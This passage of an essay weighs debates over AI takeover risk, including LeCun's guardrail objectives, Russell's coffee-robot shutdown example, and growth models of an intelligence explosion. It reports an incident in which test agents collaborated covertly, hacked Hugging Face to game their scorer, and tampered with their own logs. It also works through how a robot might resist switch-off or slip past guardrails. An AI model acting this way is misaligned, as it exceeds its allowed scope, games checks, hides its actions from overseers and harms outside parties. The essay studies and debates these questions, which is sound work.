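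T(a) + λ₁G₁(a) + λ₂G₂(a) + …

where T is the task cost, each G is a guardrail and each λ sets how heavily that guardrail counts.

Suppose a household robot has to carry a knife across a kitchen, and the shortest path passes close to a child. A guardrail against moving blades near people adds a penalty to that path, so a longer path becomes the better choice. If the penalty is large enough, the guardrail works as an outright ban.

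Developers train LLMs to make dangerous answers unlikely, and LeCun said in Seoul that such fine-tuning is possible, according to 박. But an unusual prompt may get around this training, whereas a guardrail is part of the calculation every time the system picks an action. This is why LeCun describes the world models he is building at AMI Labs as more controllable than LLMs as well as more powerful, as ThePrint reports. They are more controllable only if the world model predicts the harm and the guardrail recognises it. A knife is easy to describe, but deceiving somebody or gradually making a person unable to object is much harder to define, so a system would probably have to learn such guardrails from examples.

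He trusts trial and error to fix the failures that remain. He often points out that jet engines became reliable through decades of building, testing and repair, not through a single discovery, and he thinks AI will become reliable the same way. 박 quotes him telling the audience in Seoul that, given suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He also said that AI advances gradually and in many fields, so no machine with superhuman powers could appear all at once. Trial and error depends on this gradual progress, since developers can learn from failures only if the early ones are small.

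Aviation partly supports LeCun's argument, because people have made very dangerous machines very safe without first having a complete theory of them. But an AI system trained to score well on tests might behave better in testing than in use, which an engine with a cracked blade does not do, and developers would then draw the wrong conclusion from a clean result. Aviation's record also owes much to compulsory certification and to crash investigators who don't answer to the manufacturer. AI has little of either, so LeCun assumes a good deal when he refers to suitable standards.

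### Fetching the coffee

The main objection to the tool view is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for many of the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and later Bostrom developed it. A machine built to cure a disease, win at chess or make coffee can't do so once somebody has switched it off. Money, computing power and freedom from interference also help with most tasks. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, imagined a machine that is told to settle a hard mathematical conjecture and takes over the world's computers only as a means to that end.

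LeCun and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued about this in public in 2019. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had argued in "Don't Fear the Terminator", an essay for *Scientific American*, that intelligence produces no drive to dominate. When LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Somebody nearby may switch the robot off, and the robot can stop them. If the reward is all that counts, the robot's best plan includes stopping that person even if the risk of being switched off is small, so it would do this without any hatred, ambition or instinct for survival.

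LeCun answered that the example assumed people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would give it a terrible objective with no safeguards. He said competent designers would add terms to the objective, and add more whenever the machine did something they had not foreseen. He also argued that if a machine did go wrong, a second one built only to stop it would win, because specialised machines beat general ones.

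Each side is partly right, as a simple example illustrates. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, and there is a 10% chance that somebody switches it off first. It can accept that risk or prevent the switch-off without any effort.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Accept the risk | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Prevent the switch-off, no penalty | 1.0 |
| Prevent it, with a penalty of 0.05 | 0.95 |
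| Prevent it, with a penalty of 0.2 | 0.8 |

The robot does better by resisting if there is no penalty for it, as Russell said, but any penalty above 0.1 makes it comply, as LeCun said. LeCun considers this ordinary engineering, like putting a brake on a lift, and he is right for a robot with one job and one off switch.

The required penalty grows with what the robot stands to lose. If being switched off would mean losing a thousand future deliveries, avoiding a 10% risk of it is worth 100 deliveries to the robot, and a penalty of 0.2 no longer deters it. LeCun could reply that designers should make the ban absolute. That deals with the size of the penalty, but the ban still has to cover every way of resisting. Suppose the designers penalise the robot for blocking the switch, but don't think of its locking the kitchen door or telling the person that the coffee is for a sick relative. If one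 of these tricks wastes only 0.02 in effort, it is worth 0.98 to the robot, which is still more than 0.9. Russell compares this to tax law, where people with enough at stake keep finding ways to avoid tax that legislators did not foresee.

A system could learn a general guardrail against resisting instead of working from a list, but it would then have to detect forms of resistance it had never encountered. If a planner considers 1,000 ways of avoiding a switch-off, and its guardrail has a 99.9% chance of rejecting each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, assuming the errors are independent. Because the planner searches for the most efficient plan, it will tend to pick the one the guardrail missed. LeCun uses the same arithmetic against language models, with tokens in place of plans. The argument has a similar weakness in both cases, since a second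 check might catch what the first one missed.

Russell thinks the problem can be solved, but in a different way. With Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, he proposed that a robot should be uncertain about what people want and should treat a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence. Suppose the robot assigns an 80% chance that fetching the coffee is worth 1 to its owner and a 20% chance that it does harm, worth −2. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the owner knows which is true and can switch the robot off, the harmful case becomes 0 and the expected value rises to 0.8. This gives the robot an incentive to keep the switch working. The incentive disappears if the robot becomes certain about what its owner wants, or if it concludes that the owner often makes mistakes.

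LeCun's charge that only fools would build a machine with a bad objective is partly a claim about people. Russell disputed it in *Human Compatible*, published the same year. Clever people at social media companies had chosen a poor objective for their recommendation systems, maximising clicks, because clicks were easy to measure. In Russell's account, the systems learned to make users more predictable by changing their tastes.

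However, instrumental convergence has its own limits. It shows that staying switched on would be useful to a machine with almost any goal, but not that the machine will act to stay on. The coffee robot gains only 0.1 by resisting, so it would comply if resisting took even modest effort or risk. A machine that works on short tasks and cares about nothing afterwards has less to gain from resisting than one with a plan for the next decade. Controlling humanity would also require far more than disabling one switch, including abilities and opportunities that the example leaves out. The argument refutes the claim that a machine must want power before it will resist people, but it does not make a takeover likely.

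The pioneers of deep learning disagree about how much this matters. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, warns that machines with their own "preservation goals" could threaten humanity with extinction within ten years, according to *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### The break-in at Hugging Face

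Both men were arguing about an imaginary robot in 2019, but in July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share models and data. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of data to prove it had succeeded.

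OpenAI let three outside researchers study what happened. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to work in isolation, had discovered a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

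The test mistakenly included some impossible tasks, in which the specified weakness could not be used to break in. Agents given these tasks looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden strings without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how each agent had obtained its string. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up the check they expected.

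Many details of the episode do not fit a simple software malfunction. The agents divided up the work, and one of them sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments during the periods when it was active. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the shared message board soon joined the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but joined because they judged that the group's research into cheating would be widely useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

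Agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions, and in about 7% of the transcripts they succeeded in places, always on a small scale. When the investigators saw agents give a reason, it was always to fool the automated scorer, never people. That makes the finding less alarming, though a scorer is one way people keep track of what their systems do.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, an online discussion of the report, notes that at least one agent judged another agent's actions to be malicious and refused to join in. So agents in the same test could reach opposite decisions about the same act. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the investigators studied only those that used the message board, so their figures do not show how an average agent would behave.

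### Leaky sandboxes or a warning shot

LeCun has "zero concerns" about the incident. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He described OpenAI's sandboxes, sealed environments for running untrusted software, as "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

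Korman (2026) takes a similar view of another case in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, in which an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal. Korman calls the danger revealed by the breach "a mundane one" and argues that the labs make it worse by worrying about "a coming machine god".

To AI safety advocates, the attack on Hugging Face looked like a real example of the coffee robot problem. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) called it "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels at once than he had thought possible. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

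The investigators' findings support LeCun on prevention. Better isolation would have kept the agents from finding one another, and a more careful check of the tasks would have removed the reason many of them looked for cheats. But the tool view is a claim about what agents will try to do, and this kind of prevention doesn't settle that because it works by limiting what they can reach.

If his remark that the agents did as they were asked means that OpenAI told them to attack outside companies, or that they thought this was part of the job, the evidence is against him, because agents recognised that the attack was out of scope. He is largely right if he means that they were pursuing a high score, the goal the test had set. But then he is describing instrumental convergence, because the agents were given a harmless-sounding goal and found that breaking into another company's computers would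 help them achieve it. Russell's argument doesn't require a machine to invent its own final goal.

The incident poses a different problem for Russell's side. His robot resists being switched off because it could not then collect its reward. Some of the agents instead risked ruining their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the group. The sacrifice was sometimes small, since other agents deliberately sought volunteers with little of their budget left. Still, an inclination to help peers at one's own risk is not self-preservation, and nobody has shown that OpenAI gave the agents that objective. Training may have produced that inclination unintentionally. This possibility counts against LeCun's claim that machines have only the drives that people hardwire into them. Developers reward a language model for certain results and find out afterwards what it has learned, rather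 than writing its inclinations line by line.

### What would separate the two readings

Both sides would expect agents to cheat when given impossible tasks and an insecure sandbox. They should disagree about what happens once OpenAI has fixed the tasks and the sandbox. If poor containment was the whole problem, agents should then mostly get on with their tasks. If the safety advocates are right, agents will keep looking for shortcuts whenever a task is hard enough, and a more secure sandbox will only make the attempts fail. So investigators would need to count failed attempts to break out as well as successful ones.

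They could also run the same tasks again with a plain instruction to leave all outside systems alone. If attacks then fell to almost nothing, LeCun could reasonably say that the agents had lacked a clear rule. It would be much more worrying if the agents cited the rule in their reasoning and attacked anyway. The July agents knew that the attack was out of scope, which points towards the more worrying result, but they had only inferred that limit, and an inferred limit is weaker than an explicit ban.

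Wijk and colleagues note that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, although the investigation did not cover that period. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR thinks a full inquiry should answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies address its causes. If an inquiry found that training had rewarded cheating, LeCun could call this a bug and expect developers to fix it, as engineers fix an engine. That comparison would fail if the cheating stopped only in the situations the developers had tested.

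METR also wants to know whether the agents would have done something worse if the circumstances had called for it. The July investigation did not cover this question or how the behaviour arose in training. To test the question directly, researchers could put real agents in the coffee robot's position. They would tell an agent partway through a long task that a person is about to end the run, give it a way to prevent this, and vary how much of the task remains. Instrumental convergence predicts more resistance when more of the task is left. On LeCun's view, an agent with the right guardrail should not resist at all.

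How much outsiders learn will depend on their access. OpenAI set the scope of the July investigation and could redact non-public information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and they could not query the main model involved. A commenter in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wants AI companies to give outsiders the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board gets after an American plane crash. LeCun's comparison with jet engines is a good argument for this.

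These tests on language models would not settle whether his own design works. The July agents had no guardrail objectives like those he proposes, and he has long said that LLMs are the wrong foundation for controllable machines, so he can treat their misbehaviour as further evidence against LLMs. But the companies closest to superintelligence are building on LLMs, so his guardrails offer no protection against the systems people are most worried about now.

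## The argument against an intelligence explosion

LeCun trusts trial and error to make AI safe, but an intelligence explosion might leave no time for it. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) credits the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. An explosion would also make a single winner more likely, and David Sacks attacked both ideas in an August 2025 post on X.

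### No runaway leader

Just after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sacks wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong." He said the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would improve itself, leave the others "in the dust" and quickly become a godlike superintelligence.

Sacks then listed what had happened instead of a take-off, in a text that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints in full. The leading models were getting similar scores on benchmarks. Companies kept overtaking one another with each new version, which "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". Models were also specialising, in coding or maths for example, when a take-off should have produced one model that knew everything.

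His point about similar scores has held up well. At the end of September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's new model 53 points on the firm's index of AI capability, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and one point above GPT-6.1 Sol. Google's previous model of that class, about seven months older, had scored 30. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so Google had fallen behind again within two months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls the leading models "nearly indistinguishable from one another", but warns that many benchmarks are close to their ceilings, where any two good models will get similar scores.

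This is good evidence that no company had a runaway lead in 2025 or has one among released models now. It also suggests that money, chips and management still matter more to a lab's position than any head start in using AI to build AI. But *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of an explosion, predicts it for 2027, so a close race in 2025 does not contradict the forecast.

Close scores also don't show how fast the whole field is moving. If AI doubled the speed of research at every lab, the ranking could stay as tight as it is today, because researchers change employers, companies publish some of their methods, and anybody can study a rival's model once it is on sale. The explosion premise would then be true even though the single-winner premise was false.

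Rankings also leave out unreleased models. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said at a round table in October that Google would be several models further on by the time people watched the video about Argon's release, according to 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story. A company could therefore pull ahead some time before outsiders saw it.

Sacks's observation that models are specialising is his weakest. An intelligence explosion requires only a model that is very good at AI research, not one that is best at everything, and a model that specialises in code and maths has most of the abilities that AI research requires.

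Sacks hedged his argument more than its opening line suggests. "The AI race is highly dynamic so this could change," he wrote, and he allowed that a few companies might take over the market once the investment boom ends. He also said that a winner-take-all race would be more likely to have "Orwellian outcomes". He treats a single winner as a danger that competition has so far prevented. In his account, that winner could emerge for financial reasons, without self-improving software or an intelligence explosion.

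### A simple growth model

An equation helps to show what somebody is denying when they deny an explosion. Let A stand for how capable AI is, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dA/dt = c × A^r

Here c sets the initial speed and r sets how strongly today's AI speeds up the next improvement. If r is above 1, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. If r is exactly 1, capability doubles at regular intervals. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, though AI may still help a great deal with research. The table starts all three cases at A = 1 with c = 0.5 per year.

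| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 3.52 | 5.75 | 64 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

By the fourth year the three cases differ enormously. The last entry is infinite, which no real quantity can be, so something outside the equation must have stopped the growth by then. After one year, however, the three columns differ by less than 15%, and no measure of AI capability is precise enough to separate them reliably. Someone who sees steady progress during that first year therefore learns very little about r.

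The same arithmetic applies to Sacks's point about the leading pack. If two labs are on the r = 1.5 curve, three months apart, and neither copies the other's work, the leader starts 13% ahead. Its lead grows to 27% after two years and 56% after three, and three months before the end it is four times as capable. With r = 1 the lead stays at 13%, and with r = 0.5 it shrinks to about 7% by the fourth year. The explosion premise therefore predicts a close race for most of the period, with a runaway leader emerging only late in the process.

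LeCun's claim that AI advances gradually, so that no superhuman machine could appear all at once, has a similar problem. The r = 1.5 column has no sudden jump either. Capability takes 14 months to double the first time, then 10, 7 and 5. Each step is small enough to look like ordinary engineering, but the time between steps keeps shrinking, which leaves less and less time for anyone who relies on learning from mistakes. To rule out an explosion, LeCun has to say that r is at most 1 or that some limit will take effect early, and neither follows from progress being gradual.

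LeCun has not softened his position. In November 2026, Elon Musk wrote that the world had entered the singularity, two days after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* reports that LeCun replied that current systems cannot do practical, physical tasks that a child picks up naturally. This is a fair reply to the claim that superintelligence is already here, but it has less bearing on an intelligence explosion, since an AI doesn't need physical skills to write a better training program.

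### Where r comes from

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) derives this kind of curve from an equation that economists use for innovation in general. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) starts from the same one:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is now the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and at lower values the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the software improves.

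As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, the amount of labour depends on the software itself, because a program that needs half the computing power can run as twice as many copies on the same chips. If the number of chips stays fixed, E rises in step with A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

So r = 1 + λ − β, and an explosion requires λ to be larger than β. Complete automation does not guarantee this. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, r is 1.3 and progress accelerates. If β is 1.2 instead, r is 0.6 and progress slows down, even though AI does all the research around the clock.

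Even a modest gap between the two exponents would greatly speed up progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites estimates that better software alone halves the computing power needed to train a given model about every 4.5 months. If that pace stayed constant, efficiency would double nine times, a 512-fold gain, in a little over three years. If λ exceeds β by 0.37 and the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, all nine take about 18 months, and the growth rate at the end is ten times the initial rate.

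A 512-fold gain in efficiency may not amount to superintelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that if A measures efficiency, the model strictly describes a "labour explosion", in which there are more and more copies of an AI that is no cleverer than before. The paper treats the result as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, but admits that it does not model an actual intelligence explosion. LeCun and other sceptics can fairly criticise that omission. A company with a million tireless average programmers has an enormous advantage over its rivals, but it may still be unable to come up with the best scientist's ideas.

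### Harder ideas, scarce chips and slow people

Nobody knows the value of r, and most of the serious arguments against an explosion are that it is low or would fall.

One reason to doubt an intelligence explosion is that developers have already used up some of the easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. A lab can make each of these discoveries only once. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes from past data that the feedback from automated research could still outweigh the diminishing returns. But that data comes from years when people did nearly all the research, so the conclusion may not hold when they do little of it.

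Another reason is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the outcome depends on how well research labour can substitute for computing power. With the earlier values of λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, r stays at 1.3 if labour substitutes easily for chips. If the two are only moderately good substitutes and count equally in research, the effect of labour halves and r falls to 0.9. If they are poor substitutes, extra researchers soon add nothing without more chips. An explosion would then require a negative β, meaning that ideas become easier to find as software improves. This is unlikely, because a fixed staff of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

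People who expect an explosion can answer that better software lets each chip do more work, so the same data centre can run more experiments every year. This is true of small experiments. Better software helps less if a method has to work at the full scale of the next model before anybody can trust it, because companies use efficiency gains to make their biggest models bigger. I suspect that whether methods need such full-scale tests matters more than any other part of the dispute, and it is also the part on which outsiders have the least data.

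People may be a bottleneck as well. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in September 2026 that observers were conflating delegation to AI, automation, faster progress, and an intelligence explosion. He cites the precedent of software engineering, where many teams now let AI write nearly all their code but ship products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is still unclear. He expects AI to take over every task that someone can specify, while people keep the essential work in between, which is hard to specify. If that work takes up a tenth of a research project and proceeds at human speed, making everything else instantaneous would make the project only ten times faster.

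A tenfold increase would still be an upheaval, and the share of work done by humans could shrink. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who expects superintelligence by 2030, agrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less useful at work. He and Narayanan disagree about how long such gaps will last. Narayanan is not an accelerationist either. He wants people to remain a bottleneck because that keeps them in control, and he suggests regulating any research process that runs without them.

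Even if r is above 1, there is a limit to how efficient software can become. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore includes the distance to that limit in its model, along with the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to research and the losses from having many researchers work in parallel. An explosion that reached the limit after three doublings would make AI eight times as efficient, which might not be enough to put one company permanently in charge.

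### Hinton's copied minds

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at the French research institute Inria, rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion. In an interview with Libération, published in English in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he criticized Geoffrey Hinton's argument for it. As Jordan reconstructs that argument, scientists have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce the process in silicon. They can then make unlimited copies and combine what all the copies learn, which produces exponential growth and eventually superintelligence. "None of the steps in this argument is credible," Jordan said.

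He did not address the steps separately, and some are weaker than others. Hinton may well be wrong about the brain, but a machine doesn't have to learn as a brain does to do research. Copying a trained model is routine because the model is a file, and companies already run many copies of the same one. When developers train a model on many machines at once, they also combine what the copies learn.

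Jordan's case against the step from many copies to runaway growth is much stronger. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, so a million of them contribute far less than a million different researchers. The growth equation represents this with a low λ. At λ = 0.3, a million times the labour makes research only about 63 times as fast. That would be a huge gain, but the lab would get it only once. Research would keep accelerating only if the copies could keep improving themselves faster than the remaining problems get harder, and Hinton's argument, at least in Jordan's version, gives no reason to think they can.

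Jordan's views do not make him an ally of Sacks. He blames the break-in at Hugging Face on bad engineering, dismisses the AI companies' calls for a slowdown as "theater", and doubts that OpenAI has much of a business model. He also thinks that customers may abandon OpenAI and Anthropic for Chinese models that they can run themselves, which would make a single winner less likely. People can reject the explosion premise without wanting faster AI development, so rejecting it does not distinguish accelerationists from others.

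### The evidence of late 2026

Opinion was sharply divided by the autumn. On 27 September, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* by the futurist Naam (2026) made a sceptic's case against self-improving AI. The next day, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reported a warning from AI pioneers and executives that the world was not ready for a rapid explosion.

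Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research, although AI was automating parts of the work while people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

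Yet AI was doing far more of the work than before. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) cites figures from the same safety report. AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes done mostly by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, although around 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. If handing tasks to AI were enough to cause an explosion, DeepMind should have noticed signs of one by then. Narayanan would have expected this result.

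DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more excited on 29 November, when he told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) explains that he meant AI helps researchers to design, tune and debug its successors, and that he did not claim the process runs on its own. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, but they were variants of one generation with different trade-offs between speed and depth, not successive models that each built the next.

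The two statements can both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab needs more research effort every year to keep up the same pace. AI could supply that extra effort, and so be a major factor in every gain, without making progress any faster. This happens in the growth model when r is no higher than 1. Alternatively, the acceleration may have begun between October and late November, or the company may have been cautious in a safety report and boastful in an interview. Only later measurements can show which explanation is right.

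The best evidence against complacency comes from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the EA careers charity 80,000 Hours. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

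| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic together by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
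| AI solves a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium problem, in about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | OpenAI announced a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026 |

Forecasters got some things right. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for 2025 in a different survey were mostly good. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median was badly off only on Cybench, a hacking test, where it was 20 percentage points too low.

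Todd's results count against dismissing rapid progress as hype, and they weaken the case against the arrival premise. They are weaker evidence for an explosion, because growth can be much faster than people expected without speeding up further. Todd blames many of his own errors on a faster trend that began in 2024, which he had half expected to fade. In the growth model, a single change of that kind raises c but doesn't determine r. The gains also came partly from a vast increase in spending on chips, whereas the explosion premise is about software improving itself.

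He also notes that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. But the comparison so far covers only the period before the scenario's intelligence explosion, when a world with an r of 1.5 would still look much like one with an r of 0.5.

A better test would hold the task fixed and see whether improvements come faster as AI gets better at finding them. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) comes close by tracking the dates of discoveries in several fields. Discovery had clearly sped up in mathematics and in the search for software vulnerabilities. Records for training small AI systems more efficiently showed no such change, even in the two series to which language models had contributed, nanoGPT and CIFAR-10. The note calls this something of a puzzle, because researchers had reported in January that a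 simple model with very little computing power could beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried.

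## US officials who dismiss AI takeover and promote a race

Sacks's argument from closely matched models is unusual in the Trump administration because it is about what AI can do. His colleagues talk mostly about who will build, sell and use AI. Their beliefs about the technology itself show indirectly in the dangers they mention and the policies they choose.

### From safety to opportunity

Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. He said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He promised that AI would make workers more productive and would never replace human beings. The dangers he raised all come from people, not from AI with its own aims: foreign governments that use AI to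 censor and spy, regulators who stifle a young industry, and large companies that ask for safety rules because the rules would hold back smaller rivals.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, dismissed the idea of a takeover more directly at the UN Security Council in September 2025. He called existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future, an "ideological fixation", and listed it with social equity and climate "catastrophism". *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that other countries kept raising the same risk in their statements. Trump's opponents support equity and climate policy, so listing existential risk beside them makes a prediction about machines sound like a party position, but it gives no reason to think the prediction is wrong.

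He made a fuller case in February 2026 at the New Delhi summit where LeCun also spoke. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) argues that bureaucracies acting in the name of safety "increase the danger that these tools will be used for tyrannical control". On this view, the threat is that governments might misuse AI. He also complained that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts poorer countries out of the AI economy.

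Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, which he said could have been a foundation of abundance but was abandoned for decades. AI safety advocates more often compare AI to nuclear weapons. The choice matters because reactors harm people through accidents, which engineers can make rarer, as LeCun expects them to do with AI. But reactors do not try to get around their safety systems, and people disagree about whether an advanced AI would.

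He does want some rules, and in New Delhi he called for a national framework to protect children, prevent censorship, respect intellectual property and safeguard workers, with regulation tailored to each use and sector. This approach suits tools, because the harm they do depends on where people use them, but it is poorly suited to dangers that arise before a model is deployed. For example, OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

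In November 2025 Sacks attacked the people who warn of such dangers as a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The phrase echoes President Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex", the alliance of generals and arms makers whose influence he warned against in 1961. Sacks implies that people spread the belief in these dangers because it serves their interests. Torres also stresses the money that effective altruists have put into AI safety, and critics of the administration make a similar argument about its own interest in a booming AI industry. Such arguments can be a reason to examine a claim more closely, but they can't show that it is false.

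### A race with no finishing line

In January 2025, in his first week back in office, Trump signed an order making it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The order gave his science adviser, his national security adviser and Sacks, his special adviser for AI and crypto, 180 days to produce an action plan.

The administration released America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. Kratsios describes it as "a strategy for winning the AI race" that rests on innovation, infrastructure and international partnerships. According to CSIS, one of the plan's key actions is to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Trump also signed an order that month to promote AI exports. The order, excerpted in George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), calls AI a "foundational technology" and aims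 to get other countries to adopt American AI, standards and governance models.

Kratsios's speech in New Delhi shows most clearly what officials count as winning. He cited the market value of American companies, the quality of their chips and the nearly $700 billion that the four largest AI companies planned to spend on infrastructure that year, which he put at three times the cost of landing on the Moon. He added that a billion people used the leading American AI platforms, more than three quarters of them outside the United States. He called adoption the "critical bottleneck". By these measures, a country can lead in AI as it might lead in airliners or software, but the race has no end point, so the country has to keep earning its lead.

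The single-winner premise assumes a different kind of race, in which the first superintelligence gives its owner a permanent advantage. A government that believed this would guard its chips and models, and would be unlikely to help dozens of other countries build AI industries. The Trump administration instead repealed its predecessor's export framework, which had put countries such as India in a second tier. Kratsios also announced a programme to integrate foreign companies into the American "AI stack", the chips, data centres and software that AI runs on. "They build it; it's yours," he said of the infrastructure that American companies would supply.

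This generosity has a commercial motive, since countries that depend on American chips and software will keep buying them. China is a rival rather than a customer, and officials describe falling behind it as a threat to national security. But one can fear a rival's military and economic strength without expecting a single invention to settle the contest permanently. The policy looks much more like ordinary industrial rivalry than a race with one final winner, even though the word "dominance" suggests such a race.

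The official statements also contain little about the cosmic future. The January 2025 order aims to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Kratsios was talking about exports when he said that American AI was "settling a new frontier".

### September 2026: a panic, a hoax and an ideology

The arguments grew much harsher in September 2026, when the heads of the leading AI companies raised the alarm. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called on the industry to slow work on its most advanced models. Sacks called the fear a "panic" in his interview with CBS News and said it was up to AI developers to make their technology safe.

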